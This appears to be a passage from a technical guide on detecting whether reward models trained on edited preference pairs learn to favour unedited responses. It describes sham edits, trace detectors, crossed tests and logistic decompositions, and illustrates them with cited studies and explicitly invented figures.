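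Reward models can learn this sort of detail about how a data set was built. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of two collections of human preferences. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five, so they could compare how well the model ranked a pair with and without having trained on it, and look for features that predicted the results.

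Apart from how strongly the user preferred the winning response, the features most clearly linked to memorisation were by-products of data collection. In the PRISM data, where 21 language models wrote the responses, the most important feature was which model wrote each response. The reward models favoured responses from some of these language models and did much worse on new pairs in which such a response had lost. In the COMMUNITY data, one language model wrote all the responses to a given prompt, and the feature that stood out was when the user joined the study. The reward models did markedly worse on new pairs from less educated users, nearly all of whom joined in a second wave of recruitment.

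The measured features explained about half of the variation in performance on new PRISM pairs ($R^2 = 0.52$) and less for COMMUNITY (0.38). These associations may not be causal. People also preferred some PRISM models to others, so part of the PRISM result may reflect quality.

Counting wins relies on correct labels. People can check them by reading a random sample of each editor's pairs without knowing which response is the original. Held-out accuracy is a poor substitute for this check because wrong labels may barely lower it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment on HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs, in which randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between winners and losers was more sensitive, halving with about 16% of labels swapped for one reward model and 33% for a larger one.

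### Predicting the label from features that shouldn't decide it

The simplest predictor is a rule such as "the longer response wins". The developer should work out its accuracy for each editor, because an overall average can hide differences between them. In one of the caption sets that Li and colleagues built, the loser was only about 5% shorter than the winner on average. But word swaps, which made up 65% of the pairs, left the length unchanged, while spliced and reordered captions were shorter and captions from other images were 10% longer. Ordinary preference data can be quite different. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that winners were slightly longer on average, but that length alone could not separate them from losers.

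A length difference in the data doesn't determine which length preference the reward model will end up with. Li and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on the same kinds of edits. On one benchmark category, the smaller model's scores fell as responses got longer (a correlation of −0.57), while the larger model's scores rose (+0.44). In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model ordered responses by length even after training on labels that were pure noise. That preference can't have come from the labels, so it presumably came from the underlying language model or the training method.

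When a response either has a feature or lacks it, as with a bulleted list, the informative pairs are those in which only one response has the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted these in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data. When only one response had a list-like structure, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

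They then had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and compared the choices of four reward models trained on the Skywork data with the majority choice of three people. For structure, the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, because people liked structured answers too. For jargon, they disagreed on more than half. Jargon had the smaller skew in the training data but the larger disagreement, so a figure as close to even as 54.4% is no reason to ignore a feature. Averaged across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

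To check likelihood, the developer has the policy compute the log-probability of both responses, in total and per token, and counts how often the more probable one is labelled as preferred. Repeating this check with the language model that the reward model will start from is also useful, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour responses written by their own base model or a related model. If the policy and the reward model share a base model, the reward model may therefore favour the originals even before it is trained on edited pairs.

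A broader check uses a prompt-blind classifier, a model that gets the two responses without the prompt and predicts which one is labeled as preferred. Suppose the original response says to boil an egg for 10 to 12 minutes and the corrupted version says six. Six minutes is right for a runny yolk and wrong for a firm one, so nobody can tell which response is better without the prompt. A classifier that is usually right about such pairs must be using something other than how well the response fits the prompt.

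The developer should test the classifier on prompts that are absent from its training data, because otherwise it may just memorize the originals. Li and colleagues found that models trained on RLAIF-V, a public preference data set, scored 80% on the benchmark pairs that overlapped with it, while models without that training scored 60 to 64%. The models trained on RLAIF-V had no advantage on the remaining pairs.

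Some full reward models behave much like a prompt-blind classifier. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on pairs from two of its training sets. When they replaced each prompt with randomly chosen prompts from the same data, the score gaps between the two responses stayed centred on their original values.

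They also built two training sets to test this tendency. In the first, the longer response won 80% of the time. Ordinary training on this set produced a reward model that averaged 50.6% on the first version of RewardBench. Giving priority to pairs in which the responses alone explained less of the score gap raised the average to 55.8%. For the second set, they added pairs whose prompts also asked for the longest or shortest possible answer, and reversed the labels to match. A reward model that uses the prompt can fit both the old and the new pairs, but ordinary training on the mixture lowered the average from 52.0% to 46.4%.

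### Telling edit traces from real defects

A high score for the prompt-blind classifier does not prove that the pairs contain a shortcut. Good training pairs should contain differences that a model can find, and a classifier can detect some real defects without the prompt. For example, if a corrupted answer says "boil the egg for 2 to 3 minutes, until the yolk is firm", a classifier that has learned how long eggs take to boil can reject it without seeing the prompt.

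How easy the pairs are to tell apart is also a poor guide to what a reward model learns from them. Li and colleagues' reward model ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly when they changed one word per caption, and 99.6% when they changed every word on their list, an average of 13.6 per caption. But accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench rose only from 67.3% to 68.1%.

The developer needs a classifier that can use edit traces but not defects. Sham edits make this possible if they leave quality unchanged, which needs a separate check. The developer trains a trace detector to tell originals from sham edits by the same editor. The original and sham-edited egg answers, for example, give the same advice, so a detector that can pick out the originals in new pairs of this kind must be using traces. The developer then applies the detector, without further training, to the corruption pairs. If it still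 picks the originals, the same traces are present there and predict the label.

The length and likelihood checks need the same control. In a test by Li and colleagues, every scorer scored a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But the likelihood scorer penalized edited copies that were still true almost as heavily, so most of its success could have come from detecting the edit rather than the error.

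A weak detector can miss traces that the reward model will find, so the detector should start from the same language model as the reward model and process the whole response. Li and colleagues ran into the problem of truncated input when they measured their edits with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens and the captions averaged 150 words, so in 43% of pairs the edit lay beyond the cut-off and CLIP registered no change.

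A developer who knows where an editor planted an error can also look for traces of editing without sham edits. The developer can cut both responses off just before the error and train a classifier to tell which opening came from the edited response. If a script swapped only one word, the openings are identical and the classifier can only guess. If a language model also rephrased the opening, the classifier may beat chance, and since the error has been cut, it will almost certainly be using traces of the editing.

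Openings can carry much of what a reward model learns. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in every training pair to a fixed share of their length and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench:

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
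| SHP (responses written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Good answers may simply start well, so these results don't show that the reward models relied on a shortcut. They do suggest that a habit confined to an editor's first sentence could affect what a reward model learns. But none of the four studies (Qi et al., Verhoeven et al., Bharadwaj et al. and Mao et al.) used training pairs made up of an original and its own edit, so they support the hypothesis only by analogy.

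### Reading the results together

Suppose the developer runs the prompt-blind classifier and the trace detector on four batches of corruption pairs. The figures are again invented, and each gives the share of held-out pairs in which the model picked the original:

| Batch | Prompt-blind classifier, corruption pairs | Trace detector, sham pairs | Trace detector, corruption pairs | Likely explanation |
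|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 51% | 50% | Few visible traces; finding the defect mostly requires the prompt |
| 2 | 90% | 52% | 51% | Defects that are visible without the prompt, or traces that only corruptions have |
| 3 | 90% | 88% | 86% | Traces that could support the shortcut |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 55% | Sham edits with traces that the corruptions lack |

With 400 held-out pairs, random guessing scores between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so the detector's 52% in batch 2 is no evidence of a trace. That batch is still the hardest to interpret, because an editor might write in an oddly confident tone only when it plants an error, and sham edits would lack that tone. The developer can read the pairs on which the prompt-blind classifier is most confident and check whether the errors themselves are recognizable without the prompt.

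Batch 3 needs new pairs or a different editor. If the detector is equally confident about every pair, its 86% accuracy lowers the Bradley-Terry loss from 0.69 to 0.40 without any information about quality. Many pairs may contain both a trace and a visible defect, so real defects could account for more than the four points between the detector's 86% and the classifier's 90%. The developer can't tell from these figures whether a reward model would use the traces or the defects.

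In batch 4, the high score on sham pairs is weak evidence about the training data, because the editor may have rewritten whole sentences for the sham edits but changed only a number for the corruptions. The developer should make new sham edits that change about as much text as the corruptions, in the same places, and repeat the test. If a trace detector beat the prompt-blind classifier on the same corruption pairs, the classifier would need more training or more data, since it could have learned the same traces.

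Enhancement pairs change how well a trace of editing predicts the label. Suppose the detector picks the original 86% of the time in both the 7,000 corruption pairs and the 2,000 enhancement pairs from the cooking example. Choosing the response that looks unedited would then match the label in 6,020 corruption pairs and 280 enhancement pairs, or 70% of the total.

Equal numbers of the two kinds of edit cancel this advantage only if both kinds leave similar traces, as the mixture calculation showed. To check this, the developer can make one set of sham edits with the corruption procedure and another with the enhancement procedure, then train a classifier to tell the sets apart. If the classifier can do so, balancing the numbers won't be enough.

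## Testing a trained reward model with edits that leave quality unchanged

A trace of editing in the training pairs makes the original-response shortcut possible, but the reward model may still have learned to judge quality. A developer can check by testing the trained model on pairs of original and sham-edited responses, which differ in origin but not in quality. A reward model that scores only quality should prefer the original in about half of these pairs.

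### Counting wins against sham edits

The developer uses the policy to answer prompts that are absent from the training pairs. The editor that made the training pairs then makes sham edits to these answers, with its instructions changed as little as possible. If the training instruction was "change one fact so that the answer becomes wrong", the sham instruction could be "rephrase one fact so that the answer stays right". A script that swaps "red" for "blue" can swap "large" for "big" instead. The sham edits should also change about as many words as the training edits, in similar places and with a similar effect on length.

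People then compare each original with its sham edit without knowing which is which, and they can rate the two as equal. If they tend to prefer the originals, the sham edits have lowered quality, and a reward model should score the originals higher too. An editor can also improve a response without being asked to, for example by correcting a spelling mistake. That would hide a shortcut, because the gain in quality would offset the reward model's penalty for looking edited.

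Suppose the reward model scores the original higher in 230 of 400 pairs, or 57.5%. The standard error of a proportion near one half is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/400}$, or 2.5 points, so the result is three standard errors above chance. A model with no preference would score at least this far from 50% about three times in a thousand. The 95% interval runs from 52.7% to 62.3%, so the preference is probably real but modest. This calculation is valid only if the 400 pairs use different originals, because results for several sham edits of the same response tend to be correlated.

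Suppose the same reward model prefers the original to a corrupted version 92% of the time. The sham-adjusted preference is this rate minus the 57.5% rate for sham edits, or $92 - 57.5 = 34.5$ percentage points. It estimates how much more often the original wins when the edit also damages the answer. A developer who compared the 92% with chance (50%) would credit the reward model with 42 points.

The subtraction fails when both rates are close to 100%. If the reward model adds 5 points for looking unedited and subtracts 3 for a planted error, the original beats nearly every sham edit and nearly every corruption, so the adjusted preference is about zero even though the reward model detects the errors. Comparing the sham edit directly with the corrupted version avoids this, because both look edited and the sham edit scores 3 points higher.

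### Measuring the score margin

The developer should report the mean margin as well as the share of pairs the original wins, because that share ignores the size of each win. The original could beat every sham edit by only 0.01 points, and almost any difference in quality would outweigh that preference. It could also win only half the pairs but still score 0.9 points higher on average, if it wins by 2 points and loses by 0.2.

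Reward models use different scales, so a margin in points means little on its own. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, divide margins by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores on the same data set. For best-of-N, the standard deviation among responses to a single prompt is more informative, because best-of-N selects from those responses. If the scores of 16 answers to the egg question have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a mean sham margin of 0.3 points is a fifth of a standard deviation.

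An experiment outside reward modelling shows how a sham edit can change the interpretation of a margin. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) studied two language models that read a machine learning paper and score its chance of acceptance. They had an editor delete the paragraphs reporting one experimental result. For the sham edit, the editor deleted background text of about the same length.

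Deleting the result lowered one model's score by 0.046 standard deviations on average, but sham deletions, which removed no evidence, lowered it almost as much, by 0.040. In the 93 papers with both deletions, the two effects differed by 0.014, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers can reasonably mark a paper down for missing background, and some of the result deletions left the text incoherent.

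Margins this small can also be noise. When Yang and Wang added a single space to a paper, the scores moved about half as much as they did after an ordinary paragraph rewrite. Their planned analysis used a 16-bit number format whose rounding errors were large enough to hide the effects of the edits, so they rescored everything in 32-bit. A developer running a sham test should also score in 32-bit and include some edits that change only spacing, to measure how far scores move when the wording stays the same.

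### An untrained baseline and a positive control

A reward model's preference for originals may come from the language model it was built from rather than from the edited pairs. To check this, the developer can run the same test on that language model before any reward training, using the likelihood it assigns to each response as the score because it has no reward layer yet. A reward model built from the same language model but trained on ordinary pairs is a closer comparison, though it requires a second training run.

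The test also needs a positive control, a model that the developer has deliberately trained to have the shortcut. The simplest is the trace detector from the data checks, rebuilt as a reward model and trained on pairs in which the original is always preferred to its sham edit. The developer could also add a fixed phrase to one response in each pair to create a trace of known strength.

With invented figures, and 400 test pairs of each kind, the results might be:

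| Model | Original beats corruption | Original beats sham edit | Sham-adjusted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model under test | 92% | 57.5% | 34.5 points |
| Same language model, untrained, scoring by likelihood | 78% | 72% | 6 points |
| Same language model, trained on ordinary pairs | 81% | 55% | 26 points |
| Positive control | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

The reward model under test prefers the original 2.5 points more often than the one trained on ordinary pairs. The standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so the edited pairs may have added nothing to the preference. The positive control prefers the original 95% of the time, so the sham edits carry traces a reward model can detect. If the control had reached only 60%, the tested model's 57.5% would be close to the strongest preference the test could reveal.

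A null result is hard to interpret without a positive control. Yang and Wang also tested DeepReviewer-14B, a model that writes reviews, and found that its scores didn't agree with any other model's about which rewrites were improvements. But DeepReviewer-14B also failed a control in which the editor scrambled one paragraph at a time, while the two acceptance models agreed on those edits. Yang and Wang therefore drew no conclusion from DeepReviewer-14B's scores on the rewrites.

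### A sham test of a language-model judge

The term "sham-adjusted preference" comes from *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models propose research experiments and another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares the proposals. To test whether Gemini responded to a proposal's substance or its wording, Wang, Yuan and colleagues took 20 cases and targeted three qualities in turn: how well the proposal used the literature, whether it measured the right thing, and whether it stated a result that would prove it wrong.

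For each quality, they edited a single field of the proposal in two ways. One version had a subtle, natural-looking defect, and the other had a harmless rewrite in a matching style. The judge compared the clean proposal with each version, in both orders, and could declare a tie.

Before interpreting any preference, Wang, Yuan and colleagues required the judge to pass a "sham-equivalence gate", which tests whether it treats a clean proposal and a harmless rewrite as equal. The judge rated them a tie in all 40 comparisons for each quality. Its adjusted preference for the clean proposal over the defective one was 55 points for use of the literature, 78 for the measurement and 54 for the falsifying result. The adjustment subtracts the sham rate, which was zero, so these figures equal the unadjusted preferences. The judge still missed many subtle defects.

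The edits were harder to make than these results suggest. In 8 of the 20 cases, the designers had to use reserve templates because the first attempts read unnaturally. Two automated validators gave the same label for the quality a defect targeted only 66% of the time. A check for visible editing produced a guess about which side was edited for only 14 of 362 responses, but 13 of those guesses were right.

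A reward model can't pass this gate in the same way, because it scores each response and almost never gives two the same score. Allowing a judge to answer "tie" can also hide a slight preference that scores would show. For a reward model, the developer could instead require the 95% interval for the original's win rate to lie between, say, 45% and 55%. With 400 pairs, the interval extends 4.9 points either way, so only a result almost exactly at 50% would pass. With 1,600 pairs, it extends about 2.5 points, so anything from 47.5% to 52.5% would pass.

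The gate also has a different purpose here, which is to detect the original-response shortcut. A failure indicates that the reward model has learned the shortcut, provided that people have confirmed that the sham edits are as good as the originals. In the benchmark, a failure would have meant that the judge's other verdicts were unreliable.

### Editing twice

Another way to control for an editor's traces is to compare two edited responses. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) does this to measure how much an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, affects a reward model's score. A language model rewrites a response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The method compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Because both have been edited, the editor's traces should cancel out on average.

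One of their tests shows why the second rewrite is needed. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to begin with a consonant. The first letter should not affect the score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the first rewrite. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a vowel again, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6.

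Comparing the original with a single rewrite would make it look as though starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero. Across the whole data set, the error from single rewrites grew as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

The same method works for corruptions. Let $y$ be the original egg answer, $y'$ the version in which an editor has planted the wrong cooking time, and $y''$ the version in which the same editor has then put the time right. The original's lead over the corrupted version splits into two parts:

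$$r(y) - r(y') = \underbrace{r(y) - r(y'')}_{\text{effect of rewriting}} + \underbrace{r(y'') - r(y')}_{\text{effect of the error}}$$

If the three scores are 4.0, 1.0 and 3.2, the original leads by 3.0 points, of which 0.8 come from rewriting and 2.2 from the error. Reber and colleagues were interested in the second part and treated the first as a nuisance. The first part is the one that matters for the original-response shortcut, and anyone with the three scores can calculate it.

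Reber and colleagues print eight such triples, scored by a public reward model called ArmoRM. Four are short answers from a question forum, which GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened again. Lengthening raised the score by 0.029 on average, but shortening lowered it by only 0.004. The remaining 0.025 is the effect of rewriting, and it favours the edited text. Some of the originals were careless posts, one without capital letters, so part of the gain probably reflects better writing. The other four are long answers, which GPT-4o shortened and then lengthened again. Together, the two rewrites lowered the score of these answers by about 0.009 on average. Eight examples can't establish the size of either effect, but they show that rewriting can raise or lower the score depending on the text.

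Cancelling the editor's traces assumes that the editor makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions, and that those changes shift the reward by the same amount whatever the rest of the response is like. The first assumption fails if the editor adopts an oddly confident tone only when planting an error. The repaired answer then loses that tone along with the error, so the calculation counts the tone as part of the error's effect. The second fails if the reward model penalises stiff wording only in wrong answers.

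The repaired version also has to match the original in quality. In one printed example, a neutral reply described bouillabaisse as a great example of a seafood soup. GPT-4o first made the reply more positive. When it was then told to make the reply negative, it called the soup "a disappointing example". The score fell from 0.100 to 0.051 for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

### The most direct evidence: true and false edits of captions

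Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to this test on reward models trained with edited pairs. They used Qwen3-VL, a language model that also reads images, and kept it frozen. The reward model averages Qwen3-VL's internal states for a caption's tokens at one intermediate layer and applies trained weights to that average. The 2-billion-parameter version has 2,048 of these weights. In every training pair, the preferred response was an unedited human caption and the rejected one was a copy edited by a script.

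For the test, they used captions that Qwen3-VL had written for photographs. A language model and a set of templates made copies of these captions with errors planted in them. Li and colleagues also made edits that kept the caption true, which served as sham edits. They give only a lower bound of 93% for the first comparison, so the sham-adjusted preferences below are ranges:

| Scorer | Source beats a copy with one error | Source beats a copy that is still true | Sham-adjusted preference |
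|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 2 billion parameters | At least 93% | 51.2% | 42 to 49 points |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | At least 93% | 29.1% | 64 to 71 points |
| Untrained likelihood judge | At least 93% | 91% | 2 to 9 points |

Only the likelihood judge penalised true edits almost as often as false ones. The smaller reward model showed almost no preference between a caption and a true edit of it. The larger one preferred the edited caption about 71% of the time, the opposite of what we would expect if it had learned to favour the original response.

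These results are evidence against the idea that a reward model will learn the shortcut whenever the original wins every training pair. They are also evidence against the likelihood explanation for these two reward models.

These results don't rule out a small bonus for looking unedited, because another preference could have hidden it. In a separate test, the larger model's scores tended to rise with length, so it could have preferred the truly edited captions because the edits made them longer, if they did. The same effect would also inflate the model's sham-adjusted preference, which exceeds 50 points only because the sham rate is below one half. Li and colleagues don't state how many true edits they made. With 100 edits, the 95% interval around 51.2% would run from about 41% to 61%, and with 1,000, from about 48% to 54%.

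The type of reward model may matter as much as the training pairs. Razin and colleagues trained two types on the same data. Explicit reward models add a linear layer to a language model, as in Li and colleagues' work, while implicit ones score a response based on how much more likely it has become during training. The models learned to rank four handwritten replies that agreed with a statement above four that disagreed.

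Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original replies perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the replies, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100% and the implicit models' fell to about 2%. They attribute the difference to the implicit models' greater dependence on particular words. Both replies in each test pair were paraphrases, so this experiment didn't measure a preference for unedited text. But it suggests that a null result for an explicit reward model may not hold for an implicit one. Rewording can affect explicit models too, as they lost some accuracy on paraphrased chatbot responses.

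The caption result covers only reward models trained on edits made by a script, which tend to leave fainter traces than edits made by a language model. Only the last layer of these reward models was trained, whereas most developers train the whole model, which gives it more ways to pick up a trace. The winning captions in training were written by people, but the source captions in the test were written by a model, so a preference for unedited human captions might not have carried over. Li and colleagues also ran a side experiment with the policy's own captions as the winners, but they report no results on true edits for it.

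### Keeping the content the same

All of these tests depend on edits that leave quality unchanged, and such edits are hard to make in long texts. When Yang and Wang first asked a language model to improve the presentation of whole papers without altering their content, none of the 28 rewrites passed their checks. They kept the numbers but changed hedges, claims of novelty, or whether something was described as achieved or only as a goal. Replacing "this may help" with "this helps" in a chatbot's answer would be the same kind of failure.

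They then switched to rewriting one paragraph at a time. A program checked that numbers, equations, citations and headings were intact, and a second language model, which was not given any scores, checked the meaning. Of 4,712 paragraph rewrites, 90.9% passed the program's check and 70.5% passed both checks. If each paragraph independently had a 70.5% chance of passing both, a full rewrite of an eight-paragraph response would pass only about 6% of the time ($0.705^8$). A developer with long responses will therefore get more usable sham edits by changing one passage in each.

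Automatic checks also miss some errors. The language model that checked meaning rejected all 20 deliberately altered passages, but it was worse at catching natural mistakes. A checker from another company disputed 30 of 1,002 sampled items that the first model had accepted, and one author judged 13 of those 30 invalid.

Even a few bad sham edits can imitate a shortcut. Suppose a reward model has no preference for originals but correctly prefers them 92% of the time when an edit has made the response worse. If 18% of the supposed sham edits are worse than their originals, the expected win rate is

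$$0.82 \times 50\% + 0.18 \times 92\% = 57.6\%$$

which is practically the 57.5% in the worked example. The developer therefore needs to know how many bad edits got through. In Yang and Wang's blind check, a human reader found no fault in 20 accepted paragraph rewrites. With 20 items, however, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence, enough to raise the win rate to 55.8%. They also checked 59 longer combinations of edits and found no failures, which puts the limit at 4.95%. At that rate, bad edits would raise the win rate to no more than 52.1%.

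The sham edits most likely to pass a strict check are the lightest ones, which also carry the faintest traces of editing. If the training corruptions rewrote whole paragraphs and the remaining sham edits change three words each, the reward model may appear to have no shortcut because the test hardly triggers it. After checking, the developer should compare how much the corruptions and the remaining sham edits change the text, and rerun the positive control on those sham edits.

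## Testing the reward model where origin and quality disagree

A sham edit shows whether a reward model favours the original when the two responses are equally good. It can't show how often that preference outweighs a real difference in quality. To measure that, the developer needs pairs in which the edited response is better.

### The crossed test

A crossed test varies quality and origin separately, which requires four kinds of pair. The last two columns below give the accuracy of two hypothetical reward models. One scores responses only on quality and is right about it nine times in ten, and the other scores them only on whether they are originals.

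| Pair | Egg example | Quality only | Origin only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original better | Original against corrupted answer | 90% | 100% |
| Edited better | Original against enhanced answer | 90% | 0% |
| Neither edited | Two fresh answers from the policy, one saying 11 minutes and one saying 6 | 90% | 50% |
| Both edited | Sham edit against corrupted answer | 90% | 50% |

A developer who tested only on corruption pairs would rank the origin-only model first.

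Blind human comparisons, rather than the editor's instruction, should decide which row each pair belongs in, because edits sometimes don't have the intended effect. The people making the comparisons should also say how much better the winner is.

The factual questions in *RewardBench 2* have labels that don't depend on whether a model was told to make errors, although language models supplied the labels. *RewardBench 2* collected ordinary answers from several models and answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then judged the accuracy of every answer, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. *RewardBench 2* discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two judges disagreed.

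The edits in the first two rows should also be of the same kind. If corruptions change a number and enhancements add a sentence, the reward model's response to added sentences will distort the comparison. The editor can avoid this by correcting the policy's own mistakes. For example, changing an incorrect "2 to 3 minutes" to "10 to 12 minutes" is the same kind of edit as a corruption, but it makes the answer better.

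A removable marker lets a developer test the marker's effect separately from that of quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes one for PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of response pairs with safety labels. The researchers kept only pairs in which the same model had written one safe and one unsafe response. They then inserted small blue diamonds between sentences or paragraphs, and deleting the diamonds restores the text exactly. With 1,023 held-out pairs like these, a developer could put the diamonds in the safe response, the unsafe one, both or neither without changing the quality of either response. A reward model trained to penalise diamonds would serve as the positive control.

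### Separating the two influences

A logistic model can turn the results into one weight for quality and one for origin. Call the two responses in a pair $A$ and $B$. Let $\Delta q$ be 1 if $A$ is better and −1 if $B$ is. Let $\Delta o$ be 1 if only $A$ is an original, −1 if only $B$ is, and 0 if both or neither are. The model is

$$P(A \text{ scores higher}) = \sigma\big(\beta_q\,\Delta q + \beta_o\,\Delta o\big)$$

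It has no constant term because it doesn't matter which response we call $A$.

Suppose the reward model picks the original in 95% of corruption pairs and the enhanced version in 60% of enhancement pairs. Suppose also that corruptions lower quality by as much as enhancements raise it. Quality and origin work together in the corruption pairs and against each other in the enhancement pairs, so

$$\beta_q + \beta_o = \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94, \qquad \beta_q - \beta_o = \log\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.41$$

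Half the sum gives a quality weight of 1.67, and half the difference gives an origin weight of 1.27. An edit must therefore improve a response by about three quarters of the usual quality gap for the reward model to be as likely to choose the edited response as the original.

When both responses have the same origin, only the quality weight matters, and the model predicts an accuracy of $\sigma(1.67) = 84\%$. The simple average of 95% and 60% is lower, at 77.5%, because the preference for originals raises accuracy by 11 points on corruption pairs but lowers it by 24 on enhancement pairs. When an original is paired with an equally good sham edit, the model predicts that the original wins $\sigma(1.27) = 78\%$ of the time.

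With 400 pairs of each kind, both weights have a standard error of about 0.13. The 95% interval for the origin weight is then 1.02 to 1.52, and the predicted accuracy on same-origin pairs is between 81% and 87%.

These weights are in log-odds of winning. A developer who has the reward scores can also fit a linear regression to the score margins, which gives both weights in points of reward and accounts for the size of each win.

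### When the quality gaps are unequal

This calculation solves for two weights from two accuracies, so it gives an exact answer even if its assumptions are wrong. The riskiest assumption is that the quality gaps are equal. Ruining an answer is much easier than improving a good one, and a small improvement is harder to detect even for a reward model that ignores origin.

Suppose people judge that corruptions change quality twice as much as enhancements do. The equations become $2\beta_q + \beta_o = 2.94$ and $\beta_q - \beta_o = 0.41$, and the origin weight falls to 0.71. If the corruption gap is 7.3 times as large, the origin weight is zero. Every row of this table fits the original 95% and 60%, but each makes different predictions for other pairs:

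| Corruption gap relative to enhancement gap | Origin weight | Original beats sham edit | Sham edit beats corrupted | Enhanced beats sham edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.27 | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 times | 0.71 | 67% | 90% | 75% |
| 7.3 times | 0 | 50% | 95% | 60% |

The last two columns compare one edited response with another, so a general preference for originals cancels out. They measure how large each quality gap is for this reward model, so the developer doesn't have to assume that the gaps are equal. If sham edits beat corruptions 95% of the time and enhancements beat sham edits only 60% of the time, the reward model doesn't have the shortcut. This holds only if the sham edits carry about the same traces as corruptions and enhancements.

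An earlier experiment shows how easily unequal gaps in quality can look like a preference for originals. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models at OpenAI on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For one test, the researchers had people make small edits that improved summaries. For another, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it said the wrong person did something.

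Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, preferred the improved summary to the original 83.7% of the time, and the original to the version with swapped roles 97.4% of the time. Under the equal-gap assumption, these figures give an origin weight of 0.99, not far below the 1.27 in the invented example. But the reward model had not trained on edited pairs, so it could not have learned the shortcut from them.

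The likelier explanation is that swapping the roles harms a summary far more than a small edit improves it. Other people, who did not know which summary had been edited, preferred the improved version only 85.6% of the time, barely more often than the reward model did. These results support neither the original-response shortcut nor an authorship shortcut. They show that a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons can usually recognise when an edit has improved a text.

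There was a clearer difference between the reward model and people when the edit changed the length:

| Effect of the improving edit | Reward model prefers the edit | People prefer the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer summary | 89.2% | 88.6% |

The averages imply that about three quarters of the edits made the summary longer. In a crossed test, a reward model that scores longer summaries higher could therefore seem to favour enhancements, or originals if the enhancements mostly cut text. Stiennon and colleagues handled a similar problem in comparing policies by fitting a logistic regression that predicted people's choices from the log of the summaries' length ratio and which policy wrote each summary. They then set the log ratio to zero to estimate the preference at equal length. A developer can add the same length term to the model of quality and origin.

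Failed enhancements cause a similar error. If 39% of the supposed enhancements made the answer worse, a reward model that ignores origin and ranks the better response first 95% of the time would choose the enhanced version in $0.61 \times 95\% + 0.39 \times 5\% = 60\%$ of pairs. If the failures left quality unchanged instead, 78% of the enhancements would have to fail to produce the same figure. Blind labels prevent this error by moving each failed enhancement to the correct row or identifying it as a sham edit.

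Pairs of unedited responses provide another check, but they are harder to match to the edited pairs. Their errors are natural, meaning that the policy made them without being told to. *RewardBench 2* reports that its test was harder for reward models when all the wrong answers came from ordinary responses than when the wrong answers came from models told to make errors, but it doesn't give the accuracy for each version.

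Suppose the reward model scores 75% on pairs of fresh answers instead of the predicted 84%. Its quality weight might be lower than the calculation suggested, or the natural errors might be subtler than the planted ones. Pairs of edited responses are a cleaner check because they contain the same planted errors as the corruption pairs. But pairs of fresh answers are closer to what the reward model will score in use, so the developer should report results on both.

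The benchmark result is not evidence for either shortcut. A model told to make an error writes a new answer instead of editing an existing one, so the pairs contain no original. The planted errors may also be more obvious than natural ones. The result does suggest that high accuracy on planted errors is a poor predictor of how well a reward model detects the policy's own mistakes.

### Adding originals from a second model

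So far, every original has also been the policy's own writing. The weight of 1.27 could therefore reflect a preference for unedited text, a preference for the policy's style, or both. Unedited responses from a second model can separate these, and so can having the policy edit those responses. For pairs of equal quality, the two preferences make these predictions:

| Pair | If the reward model favours unedited text | If it favours the policy's writing |
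|---|---|---|
| Policy's original against an outside editor's sham edit of it | Original | Original |
| Second model's original against an outside editor's sham edit of it | Original | No preference |
| Policy's original against second model's original | No preference | Policy's original |
| Second model's original against the policy's sham edit of it | Original | Policy's edit |

The last pair is the most informative because the two preferences favour different responses.

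The logistic model then needs a third term, which is 1 if the policy wrote response $A$ but not $B$, and −1 if it wrote $B$ but not $A$. If an edit replaces only part of a response, the developer can instead use the share of words in $A$ that the policy wrote minus the share in $B$.

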